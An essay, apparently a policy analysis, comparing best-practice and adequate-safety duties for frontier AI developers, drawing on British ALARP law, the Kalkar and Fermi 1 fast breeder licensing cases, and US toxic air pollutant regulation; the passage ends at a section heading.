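# Best-available practice and adequate safety as benchmarks for frontier AI developers

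## Two benchmarks for a safety duty

A safety duty is an obligation to limit the harm an activity does to other people. Legislatures create these duties by statute, courts apply them when deciding who pays for an injury, and companies sometimes take them on in published policies. Every duty needs a measure of how much safety is enough, and regulators of factories, power stations and polluters have long used two. Anyone who writes rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now has to choose between the same two measures.

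A best-available-practice benchmark requires an operator to use the most effective measures now in use or known, whatever risk remains. An adequate-safety benchmark requires the operator to keep the remaining risk at or below an acceptable level, whatever measures that takes. For example, a chemical works that fits the best filters on the market meets the best-practice benchmark even if its neighbours still breathe harmful air. Under the adequate-safety benchmark, if no filter on the market reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the works has to close, shrink or make something else.

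A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an operator has applied its mitigations. A risk ceiling is the highest residual risk that a rule allows or a company accepts, and a stop rule bars development or release while the risk is above the ceiling. An adequacy benchmark needs both, because a ceiling without a stop rule is only a target. Best practice needs neither, and by itself it never bars development or release, because an operator can always do the best that anyone knows how to do. Lawyers often express best practice as the "state of the art", which loosely means the most advanced methods known at a given time, though legal texts define the phrase in different ways.

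### An invented example

Suppose a regulator is concerned with one kind of catastrophe, such as a biological attack planned with an AI model's help, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. Let u be the yearly risk from a model with no mitigations, and let e be the share of that risk that the best known measures remove. The residual risk is then u(1 − e). In this example, which uses invented numbers, the ceiling T is 1 in 100,000 a year and e is 90%.

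A fairly weak model with u = 1 in 100,000 meets the adequacy ceiling without any mitigations. Best practice still requires its developer to apply every known measure, which lowers the risk to 1 in a million, a tenth of that ceiling.

A much more capable model has u = 1 in 1,000. With all the measures in place, its residual risk is 1 in 10,000. Its developer has done everything that best practice requires, and the risk is still ten times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, the developer needs u(1 − e) to be no greater than T, so e must be at least 1 − T/u. For this model T/u is one hundredth, so the measures would have to remove 99% of the risk, while the best known measures remove 90%.

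| Unmitigated yearly risk (u) | Residual risk with the best known measures (e = 90%) | Share of risk that adequacy requires the developer to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

The two benchmarks coincide at u = T/(1 − e), here 1 in 10,000. Below that point, best practice is the stricter duty, and the developer of a harmless model may spend heavily for very little reduction in risk. Above it, adequacy is stricter, because best practice permits a risk that adequacy forbids. As models grow more capable, u rises, so the stricter duty can change from best practice to adequacy even if the developer's conduct stays the same.

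A developer stuck above the ceiling can wait for better measures, build or release a less capable model, or persuade somebody to raise the ceiling. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes the same dependence using measurable indicators, where fixing any two of the tolerated risk, the model's capability and the strength of the mitigations determines the third. The paper adds that few mitigations exist for the most consequential AI risks, so in practice developers can mainly vary capability.

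The example's weakness is that it assumes someone knows u. If experts could say only that u lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the adequacy verdict could be anything from "safe with no measures" to "unsafe with all of them", while the best-practice verdict would stay the same.

### The case for each benchmark

Best practice is appealing largely because it can be applied without measuring risk. An inspector can check a plant against a list of recognised measures. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes most of its everyday judgements this way. HSE explains in its guidance for inspectors that a firm following relevant good practice need not work out risk, cost and feasibility for itself, because the people who established the practice have already weighed them.

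A best-practice benchmark also requires lagging operators to improve. Under the US Clean Water Act, as the Center for Progressive Reform describes it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets discharge limits for some industrial polluters based on what they could achieve with the "best available technology economically achievable". A plant with old equipment has to meet those limits even if the river below it is in no danger. The word "economically" matters because a benchmark that ignores cost can be absurd. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 HSE policy statement, gives the example of furniture makers having to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

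Requiring best-available practice can be wasteful, but it has a more serious problem. If the best known practices are not good enough, the whole industry can comply and still be dangerous.

The main argument for adequacy is that it still binds in that situation. It also gives an operator that cannot meet the ceiling a reason to pay for better measures. Best practice creates a more mixed incentive. A firm that demonstrates a better method raises the duty for everyone, including itself, though a firm that already has the method may welcome a duty that binds its rivals to it.

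However, somebody has to choose the ceiling and measure the risk. *Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards* (Livermore and Revesz, 2014) argues that the American national air-quality standards, which EPA must set on health grounds without considering cost, have a "stopping-point problem". If every dose of a pollutant does some harm, evidence about health gives no reason to stop at one level rather than a lower one, so the choice must rest on something else. On measurement, HSE records a complaint that officials who apply fixed limits often reason from worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, and so overstate the risk and spend too much on reducing it.

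### The British test

British regulators use both a ceiling on risk and a duty to go below it. The arrangement goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the regulator publish guidelines, based on public opinion, on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. In its response, HSE remarked that calling industrial risk "tolerable" was new.

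The resulting framework divides activities by the risk that they create:

- In the unacceptable region the regulator rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
- In the tolerable region people put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, on condition that the operator assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time.
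- In the broadly acceptable region the risk is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and the regulator does not usually press for more.

HSE published figures for the boundaries between the regions, for risks of death only:

| Risk | Boundary |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker: unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public, from a risk imposed in the wider interest of society: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 a year |
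| Death of a worker or a member of the public: broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| A single accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more: intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 a year |

These are guidelines, and HSE warns against treating them as rigid. The upper limits are also generous, and HSE says they "rarely bite". Risktec, a risk consultancy, traces the 1 in 1,000 figure to the risk that miners, quarry workers, demolition workers and deep-sea fishers faced at the time. By 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying.

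The test therefore depends mostly on its other half, the duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case on the phrase is the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A colliery timberman died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him because of a hidden defect. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to secure the roof and sides of every such road, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. According to a case summary by the advice organisation CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Board failed to prove it. Its officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support that stretch of road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports.

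Lord Justice Asquith said the owner should have weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

This test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* illustrates the extremes: spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. Between these extremes, a measure can cost more than its benefits are worth and still be compulsory. The regulator's 2001 benchmark for the value of preventing one death was about £1 million, so a measure that cost £2 million for each death prevented would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test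 but might still be required. HSE has no formula for when disproportion becomes gross, and it disregards whether the particular firm can afford the measure. The test's legal basis is a little weaker than its standing suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, a safety trade-press article, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, the statute at the centre of the modern system.

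ALARP resembles best practice but can require either less or more. It does not automatically require the best controls on the market, and a high standard that a few employers have chosen for themselves does not bind the others. But HSE tells inspectors that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough, so a regulator can find fault with every employer in it.

With T as the upper limit, the British test addresses both kinds of divergence in the invented models. The developer of the weak model is under the limit but must still adopt each measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, which may be some of the measures or none. The developer of the capable model may not proceed, however diligent it has been, unless someone accepts that there are exceptional reasons.

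In practice, the ceiling is less independent of what industry already does than this suggests. The limit for workers was based on the risk that people in the most dangerous trades already faced. The limit for accidents that kill 50 people was based on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. British rules of 2001 set a maximum lawful exposure for some hazardous substances, and officials fixed it at the level that was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. A ceiling chosen in this way will seldom shut an industry down. It could not have produced the verdict on the capable model in the example, because the regulator would have set the limit at the level the best measures achieved.

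### Why frontier AI raises the question

The British test depends on recognised good practice and an estimate of the risk, both of which frontier AI mostly lacks. Where a technology is too new to have recognised good practice, HSE tells its staff to follow existing practice as far as it goes and then return to "first principles". This means comparing the remaining risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it further, which requires some estimate of the risk.

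Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address systems built for particular tasks, and that the field has changed too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to replace them. A best-practice duty would therefore have to take much of its content from what developers already do. There is also no stable estimate of how much risk the known measures remove. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of production models from seven companies.

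AI risk is also difficult to measure. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power can estimate such figures by tracing the consequences of an initial fault forwards and the causes of an accident backwards. Ziosi and colleagues judge the equivalent modelling for AI to be at an early stage, and there are no relevant historical data for modelling loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or halt an AI system. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may yield a very broad plausible range rather than the clear threshold a regulator wants.

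Developers have nonetheless made a promise that resembles an adequacy standard. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They do this through safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger stronger mitigations. A capability threshold is only a proxy for risk, because it describes what a model can do and doesn't specify how likely anyone is to come to harm. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no developer had explicitly set a tolerated level of risk. They argue that regulators should set one by a democratically legitimate process, as in aviation. Until then, they say, each developer sets its own tolerance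 implicitly through the mitigations it chooses, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Some developers also judge their models by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' systems already pose.

A developer can show adequacy without a settled list of measures by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The burden of proof lies with the developer, as it lay with the mine owner in 1949. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits AI as it stands. Engineers designed it for mature technologies, and it cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of.

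Raman and colleagues would go ahead anyway, with thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and a margin of safety to allow for error. If the developer of the capable model in the example could be wrong about u by a factor of ten, this margin would require it to aim for a residual risk of 1 in a million, and its measures would have to remove 99.9% of the risk instead of 99%.

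## Licensing the first fast breeder reactors in Germany and the United States

Nuclear regulators have sometimes had to license types of reactor that nobody had run long enough to know how often they fail. A fast breeder reactor uses fast-moving neutrons to make plutonium from uranium that ordinary reactors cannot use as fuel, and it can make more fuel than it consumes. Its coolant must not slow the neutrons much, so it is usually liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water.

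Fast breeders also have an unusual failure mode. If the fuel melts and packs together, the chain reaction can speed up. The United States permitted construction of a fast breeder on Lake Erie in 1956, and West Germany permitted one at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, in 1972. Both times, engineers had designs to guard against this failure but little operating experience to test them against. Opponents challenged both permits in court, and the two countries' highest courts ruled on how much safety an operator has to show, and when.

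### The Kalkar decision

The Kalkar reactor, SNR-300, was a prototype. According to a publication in the archive of the Dutch Laka Foundation, the West German and Belgian governments helped pay for its development. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license it only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology".

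The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A local court dismissed his claim, but the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for fast breeders, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), that court upheld the Act. It held that parliament had to decide whether to use nuclear energy, and had done so, but could leave the technical content of "necessary precaution" to licensing officials, who were better equipped to keep adjusting safety measures as knowledge changed. The judges thought that rigid rules, even if they could be written, would make reactors less safe over time, and they called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights".

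To explain what the wording demanded, they compared it with two weaker formulas in German safety law.

Some statutes require an operator to follow the "generally recognised rules of technology". An official or a judge then only has to find out what most practitioners think. This standard is easy to apply, but it lags behind technology, since most practitioners have to accept a better method before anyone is obliged to use it.

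Other statutes refer to the "state of technology", often translated as "state of the art", a phrase that the EU's code for AI developers defines in its own way. A method can meet this standard before the trade has generally accepted it or confirmed it in practice, so the standard changes sooner. But officials and judges can no longer rely on a majority view and have to settle disputes between engineers themselves. They can still require only what is feasible. BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment agency, finds the same grades of clause in Swiss, German, Austrian and EU law. It defines the state of technology as a scientifically developed technique that firms can use on economically acceptable terms, which makes the standard a best-available-practice benchmark.

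Germany's Atomic Energy Act refers to the "state of science and technology". The applicant must take the precautions that the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, so the standard changes as research advances. The licensing authority decides what those precautions are. It cannot rely only on what other plants have installed, because scientists may consider a safeguard necessary before any plant has it.

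The judges held that current technical feasibility does not limit the precaution the law requires, so the authority must refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet build such a safeguard. This stop rule makes the Act an adequate-safety benchmark. In the invented example, the capable model's developer has measures that remove 90% of the risk when 99% is necessary. That developer could satisfy the "state of technology" and would still get no licence under the Act.

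Marburger (1981), a law professor, derived a similar principle from the constitution in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*. He argued that because the state has a duty to protect life, it may not permit new kinds of technology until their risks are sufficiently controllable. He also thought the state was obliged to make more rules that reduce the total risk from technology, and to give special weight to risk-reducing technologies when it funds research.

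### The risk that citizens must bear

The Federal Constitutional Court held that the authority may grant a licence under the Act even though nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. It rejected the reading that "necessary" precaution meant removing all risk, which would have forbidden every reactor. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the consequences would be.

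German lawyers call this the "the more, the less" formula. If risk is probability multiplied by damage, p × D, and the law tolerates risk up to some constant k, then the highest permitted probability is k/D, and an accident that would do 100 times as much damage has to be 100 times less likely. The judges required the probability to fall as the damage grows, but they did not say how steeply or give a value for k.

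Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asked whether a damaging accident appeared "practically excluded" given the state of science and technology. It attributed any uncertainty beyond that threshold to the limits of human knowledge, and held that all citizens must bear it as a condition of living in a technological society. The German term for this remainder is *Restrisiko*, or residual risk. It is narrower than residual risk as used so far, because a plant with every known mitigation can still pose more risk than the German term covers.

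Ernst Benda, then president of the court, discussed the test in a lecture in *Technische Risiken und Recht* by Benda, Joschek and colleagues (1981). He had not sat in the chamber that decided the case. He said that citizens have no fundamental right to a life without risk, only a claim that the state minimise it, and that a demand for absolute safety would rule out nearly all use of technology. But the level below which the remaining risk is tolerable was "extremely controversial" in nuclear law, and he thought the Kalkar judges had done little to clarify the terms and had probably not meant to.

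Part of the difficulty was that experts could not derive the probability of a core melt from everyday experience or past accidents and had to extrapolate it. Routine radiation was easier to deal with, and Benda cited regulations that capped the dose from a plant at 30 millirem, a figure the Federal Administrative Court had treated as the outer limit of the required precaution. The Kalkar judges gave no such figure for severe accidents, whereas British regulators later published numerical limits.

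Under the decision, the authority also kept some discretion to refuse a licence even if the applicant met every statutory condition, and parliament had a continuing duty to reconsider its choice if new dangers became apparent. The court did not yet require parliament to reconsider, partly because Kalkar was only a prototype, meant to inform a decision on industrial use that parliament would make in the 1990s at the earliest.

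### Building first: the Fermi 1 litigation

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 split licensing into two steps. A company obtained a permit to build a reactor, built it, and then applied for a licence to operate it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made both decisions, also had the job of promoting nuclear power.

In 1956 the Commission gave the Power Reactor Development Company a provisional permit to build a fast breeder, later named Fermi 1, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety had reported that summer that not enough was known to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. *Atomic Energy Law*, a contemporary note in the *Michigan Law Review*, recounts that several unions intervened on behalf of members whose health and property they considered at risk, that the Commission held hearings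 and confirmed the permit in 1959, and that the federal appeals court in Washington then set it aside. According to Justice Brennan's opinion for the Supreme Court, this was the first contested licensing case the Commission had decided.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit. It held that the Commission had to make a positive finding that the reactor's operation would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before the reactor could run, but could leave this definitive finding until the company applied to operate. To issue the construction permit, the Commission needed only reasonable assurance that the company could build and operate a facility "of the general type proposed" at that location without undue risk. The Court also rejected the appeals court's view that the Commission needed "compelling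 reasons" to permit a reactor near a large city.

This arrangement suited an unproven design. Only money was at risk until the reactor was fueled, and engineers could keep testing fuel and components during construction. The Commission would then judge the finished plant instead of preliminary plans.

Justice Douglas's dissent, which Justice Black joined, began with the text of the Act. The Act required a finding of adequate protection only in its section on licence applications, and it treated a construction permit as a licence. The section on construction permits contained no separate safety standard. Under that section, the company would receive an operating licence once it had finished the plant in line with its permit and the Act, unless someone showed good cause against it. Douglas concluded that the Commission had to find the reactor safe before construction started, and he called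 the majority's approach "light-hearted".

Justice Douglas also had a practical objection. He argued that after a company has spent millions on a plant, the momentum is on its side, and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Brennan answered that the Commission had no authority to consider the company's investment, and that the company had accepted the risk of losing all its money. The Court would not assume in advance that the Commission would exceed its powers. The two justices disagreed about how officials behave, which the text of a statute could not settle.

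### Whether cost may count

"Adequate protection" remained the American standard after 1974, when Congress split the Commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Act did not define the phrase. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on "backfitting", which means requiring changes to plants already licensed. The rule generally required such changes to bring a substantial gain in safety that justified their cost.

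The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The judges read the Act as giving the NRC two kinds of power. The NRC must ensure adequate protection, and it may not consider cost when deciding what level of protection is adequate or enforcing that level. It may also require safety beyond that level, and may weigh the cost when it does so. The 1985 rule was ambiguous about which power it governed. The judges added that adequate protection did not mean zero risk.

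The NRC rewrote the rule to exempt changes needed for adequate protection, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989. Cost could still influence how an operator reached the required level when more than one method would work. The challengers complained that the NRC had never defined "adequate" precisely, but the court allowed the agency to keep deciding case by case.

The result is a minimum level of safety that applies regardless of cost, with cost-benefit analysis for measures beyond it. German lawyers had reached much the same position. Marburger reports that writers on nuclear and environmental law held that averting "danger" was an absolute duty, and that costs had to be proportionate to benefits only for precautions against risks below the danger threshold.

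Marburger accepted that cost is irrelevant where there is clearly a danger, but he objected that the boundary is seldom clear because danger and tolerable risk differ only in degree. He thought that the decision about where the absolute duty begins should take account of what society loses by giving up the activity. If safety demands became so expensive that a country could not supply itself with energy, he argued, they would endanger the lives they were meant to protect. He also wanted lawmakers to acknowledge openly that any standard short of perfect safety accepts a statistically certain number of deaths.

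His argument also applies to the American rule. The regulator is not allowed to consider cost when it sets the level of adequate protection, but it does not have to define that level. It can therefore consider cost without admitting it, and outsiders will find this hard to prove.

### What became of the two plants

The Commission let Fermi 1 start in 1963, at first at very low power. On 5 October 1966, as the operators were raising the power, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Engineers had added the zirconium plates late in the design as an extra safety measure. The operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and no significant contamination escaped from the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently after the Commission declined to extend its licence in 1972.

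The accident is weaker evidence against building first than it may seem. The fuel melted after the Commission had made the safety finding that the law required. An earlier finding, on Douglas's timetable, would have relied on a less complete design, and it is hard to see how it could have caught a plate that engineers added later. The accident does show that a regulator can find protection adequate despite a serious fault that nobody has foreseen. But the statute was meant to protect the public, and the public was not harmed. A single event cannot show whether that was because the margins were good or because the power was still low.

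The SNR-300 fast breeder reactor at Kalkar never operated. Morgenstern (1987), in *Kalkar Nuclear Power Plant (SNR-300)*, reported that by early summer 1986 construction and non-nuclear testing were practically finished and the plant was technically ready for nuclear commissioning, but it still lacked the necessary licences. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history from the Karlsruhe research centre where the breeder project began, blames the governing party of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had decided to abandon nuclear power and whose government did the licensing. According to the history, the project ended in March 1991 "for political reasons", after its owners had spent about 7 billion marks. The centre had championed the reactor, so its account is not neutral.

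The legal record gives it some support. The study service Quimbee's brief of a later case, *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*, states that the reactor had been meeting all the prescribed licensing requirements until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The state then wanted to reassess the reactor's safety because of Chernobyl, the federal government instructed it how to proceed, and the state challenged the instruction in the Federal Constitutional Court. The state lost in 1990, but the reactor still had no operating licence.

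Kalkar is therefore not an example of a plant that failed the German test. The authority did not find that a necessary precaution was impossible to build, so the stop rule was never the official reason for ending the project. Kalkar is some evidence against Douglas's fear of momentum, since the state government was prepared to leave a finished and very expensive reactor idle. But that government opposed the technology, while Douglas was worried about an agency that wanted it to succeed.

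The two systems were also more alike in practice than the judgments suggest. German authorities licensed Kalkar in stages as well, beginning with a partial construction permit in 1972, and the plant was largely complete before there was a final decision on whether it could operate. The German rule was stricter about what an applicant eventually had to show, but it still allowed a developer to spend most of the money before showing it.

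### What the German rule depends on

Under the Kalkar decision, a plant may not operate when no known method is good enough, a case that best practice leaves open. American law reached a similar answer by requiring a positive safety finding, though the Supreme Court did not discuss what should happen if no adequate safeguard existed.

The German approach relies heavily on the licensing authority. A judge with no technical training can apply the "generally recognised rules" by asking what the trade does. To apply the "state of science and technology", somebody has to read the research, decide which scientists to believe where they disagree, and judge whether an accident is practically excluded. German authorities had help from specialist inspection bodies and a federal commission of reactor experts, and courts largely accepted the authorities' conclusions. In its 1985 judgment on the planned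 Wyhl plant, the Federal Administrative Court relied partly on Kalkar in ruling that judges should not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own, according to a summary quoted in a brief against the Biblis plant published by the physicians' organisation IPPNW. The protection citizens got from the standard therefore depended on how strictly the authority applied it.

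"Practically excluded" can also be used to argue for or against a project. An authority that favours a project can accept an expert's estimate that a meltdown is too unlikely to matter, since the decision sets no numerical limit, and one that opposes the project can order another study. After Chernobyl, the state and the federal government drew opposite conclusions from the same statutory words. A numerical ceiling would have left less room for such disagreement, although officials would still have had to rely on extrapolated probabilities to apply it.

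Defenders of the open standard can reasonably reply that a figure fixed in 1959, when parliament passed the Act, would have reflected what people then knew about reactors. The judges were right that such a rule can become outdated. Someone has to exercise judgment about a new technology, and a public authority that answers to an elected government is a better choice than the company that wants the licence. This argument is strongest where the authority has engineers who can challenge the applicant's calculations. Without them, the authority would probably adopt the applicant's view of what the state of science requires.

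Both conditions are harder for frontier AI developers to meet. Ziosi and colleagues found AI risk modelling immature, so an authority would have little basis for calling an AI catastrophe "practically excluded". The line between building and operating is also less clear for AI. An unfuelled reactor cannot melt down, so the Supreme Court could treat construction as only a financial risk to the company. A trained model already has its capabilities before release. Thieves can copy it, and it may do damage during testing, so a rule that postponed the safety finding until release would not cover all of the danger.

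## Toxic air pollutants: from a health standard to the controls of the best performers

The breeder reactor cases concerned single plants that an authority could refuse to license, whereas toxic air pollution in the United States came from thousands of factories already running. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers air pollutants that cause cancer and other serious illness, is a rare case of a legislature trying both benchmarks on the same problem. From 1970 it imposed an adequate-safety duty. In 1990 Congress added a best-practice duty that applies first, based on what the cleanest plants in each industry achieve, and kept the adequate-safety test as a later check on the remaining risk.

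### Seven pollutants in twenty years

The 1970 Act told EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and to propose a limit for each within 180 days of listing it. The limit had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". By 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA had listed eight pollutants and finished limits for seven of them: beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides and arsenic.

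A margin of safety makes sense for a poison with a harmless dose, because a regulator can set the limit well below that dose. EPA assumed that carcinogens had no harmless dose unless strong evidence showed otherwise, and nearly every pollutant it listed was a carcinogen. Read literally, the Act therefore required zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. Listing a pollutant set a deadline for regulating it, so EPA could delay by not listing. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, blamed the trouble on a basic dispute over which factors EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable.

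The dispute reached court over vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. EPA estimated that uncontrolled plants would cause from less than one to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. In 1976 it set limits at the level the best available control technology could reach, which it expected to cut emissions by 95% and leave at most about one cancer a year. It reasoned that it could stop there if going further would close the industry at a cost "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a phrase an English judge had used about mine roofs in 1949. EPA therefore applied a best-practice benchmark under a statute that required adequate safety.

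An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing tighter limits in 1977. The agency took no final action on the proposal for more than seven years, then withdrew it in 1985, partly because no technology had been shown to consistently keep emissions below the existing limits. A second group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenged the withdrawal.

### The vinyl chloride decision

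In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, rejected both sides' readings of the law. The environmental group argued that EPA had to ban emissions whenever it could not identify a harmless dose. The judges found no sign that Congress had wanted this and pointed out that people accept some risk when they drive a car or breathe city air.

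The judges also rejected EPA's position. At the hearing, a judge asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and the cost of going lower was grossly disproportionate. The judges concluded that EPA had substituted feasibility for health.

The judges required two steps. EPA first had to decide, considering only health, what level of emissions was "safe", meaning that the remaining risk was acceptable. If no level was acceptable, the limit had to be zero. EPA then had to add the ample margin of safety, and at this step it could consider cost and technology. The margin was meant to allow for scientific ignorance. Scientists usually estimate cancer risk at low doses by drawing a straight line down from the effects of high doses, and the judges observed that such a line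 shows some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge".

The first step is an adequacy benchmark with a stop rule, and resembles the one that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found in the Atomic Energy Act. Like the German court, the D.C. Circuit declined to say how much risk was acceptable. It left EPA to decide what was acceptable "in the world in which we live".

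### One in 10,000 and one in a million

EPA answered in its benzene rules, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Benzene Emissions* (1989). For the first step, it calculates the cancer risk of a hypothetical person who breathes the highest modelled concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. EPA presumes that a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. For the second step, it tries to bring as many people as possible below a risk of about 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

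The presumption is flexible. EPA considered using a single test, such as a maximum of one cancer case a year, but decided that any one number left out too much. A risk that is small for each person may still be unacceptable if it falls on millions of people, and an estimate based on human cancers deserves more weight than one based on a few animal tests.

EPA chose 1 in 10,000 partly by surveying the other risks people live with and partly by looking at its own past decisions. The British limits also came from existing risks, but the American figure is much lower. Spread over 70 years, 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 700,000 a year, while HSE's upper limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. The comparison is rough, since EPA counts cancers and HSE counts deaths.

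EPA applied both steps in its benzene rules. Some storage tanks had a maximum risk as high as 4 in 10,000, and EPA required controls that would bring the maximum down to 3 in 100,000. At plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, existing controls had cut emissions by at least 98%. The maximum risk there was 2 in 100,000, and EPA expected about one cancer case every 300 years. EPA did not require further controls at those plants because they would have cost $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1% more.

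By 1989, EPA had a workable version of the health standard, which weakens the common view that the first phase failed because an adequacy benchmark cannot work for carcinogens. Much of the delay came from EPA's reluctance to name an acceptable risk, which it did only after losing in court. However, the method also needs a dose-response estimate for each substance, and benzene was unusually well studied.

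### How the best-performer floor works

In 1990, before it was clear whether the new method would speed up regulation, Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the statute and told EPA to regulate them by type of factory. Large sources, those emitting at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of a combination, have to meet a standard called maximum achievable control technology.

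The standard has a minimum, known as the floor, which EPA calculates from what plants already achieve:

- For existing plants, the floor is the average performance of the best 12% in the category, or of the best five plants if the category has fewer than 30.
- For new plants, it is the performance of the best-controlled similar plant.

EPA must then consider whether plants could do better still, taking cost into account. Cost cannot push the standard below the floor.

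Suppose an industry has 50 plants, and a typical one emits 20 grams of a carcinogen per tonne of product. The best 12% is six plants. If they emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 grams per tonne, their average is 4, so every existing plant must emit no more than 4. A new plant must match the cleanest and emit no more than 2. Three of the six best performers exceed the 4-gram floor and also have to improve, although in practice EPA allows for day-to-day variation in a plant's emissions.

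This calculation does not require knowing how dangerous the pollutant is. This makes it quick, but it also means the result can be too strict or too lax. The table shows the same cut, from 20 grams to 4, at different levels of danger, assuming that risk falls in proportion to emissions.

| Lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed neighbour at 20 grams | Risk at the floor of 4 grams | Position under the benzene figures |
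|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | Twice the presumptive limit, so plants would need to reach 2 grams |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100,000 | Acceptable, but EPA considers whether a further cut is worth the cost |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 10,000,000 | Already low enough before any controls |

The floor also reduces emissions only if some plants already control theirs better than others. If all 50 plants emitted 20 grams, the floor would be 20 grams, and only EPA's power to go beyond the floor could require any reduction.

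By early 2022, EPA had set technology-based limits for almost all of 169 categories of industrial source, according to *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General. That is a large improvement on the earlier health standard, under which EPA regulated seven pollutants in twenty years. The change of benchmark probably explains much of the improvement, but not all of it, because Congress also spared EPA the work of deciding which substances to list.

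In 50 of the 169 categories, all covering smaller sources, EPA used a weaker standard based on typical performance, much like the "generally recognised rules" at the bottom of the German scale. EPA never does a risk review for these categories.

### The risk review eight years later

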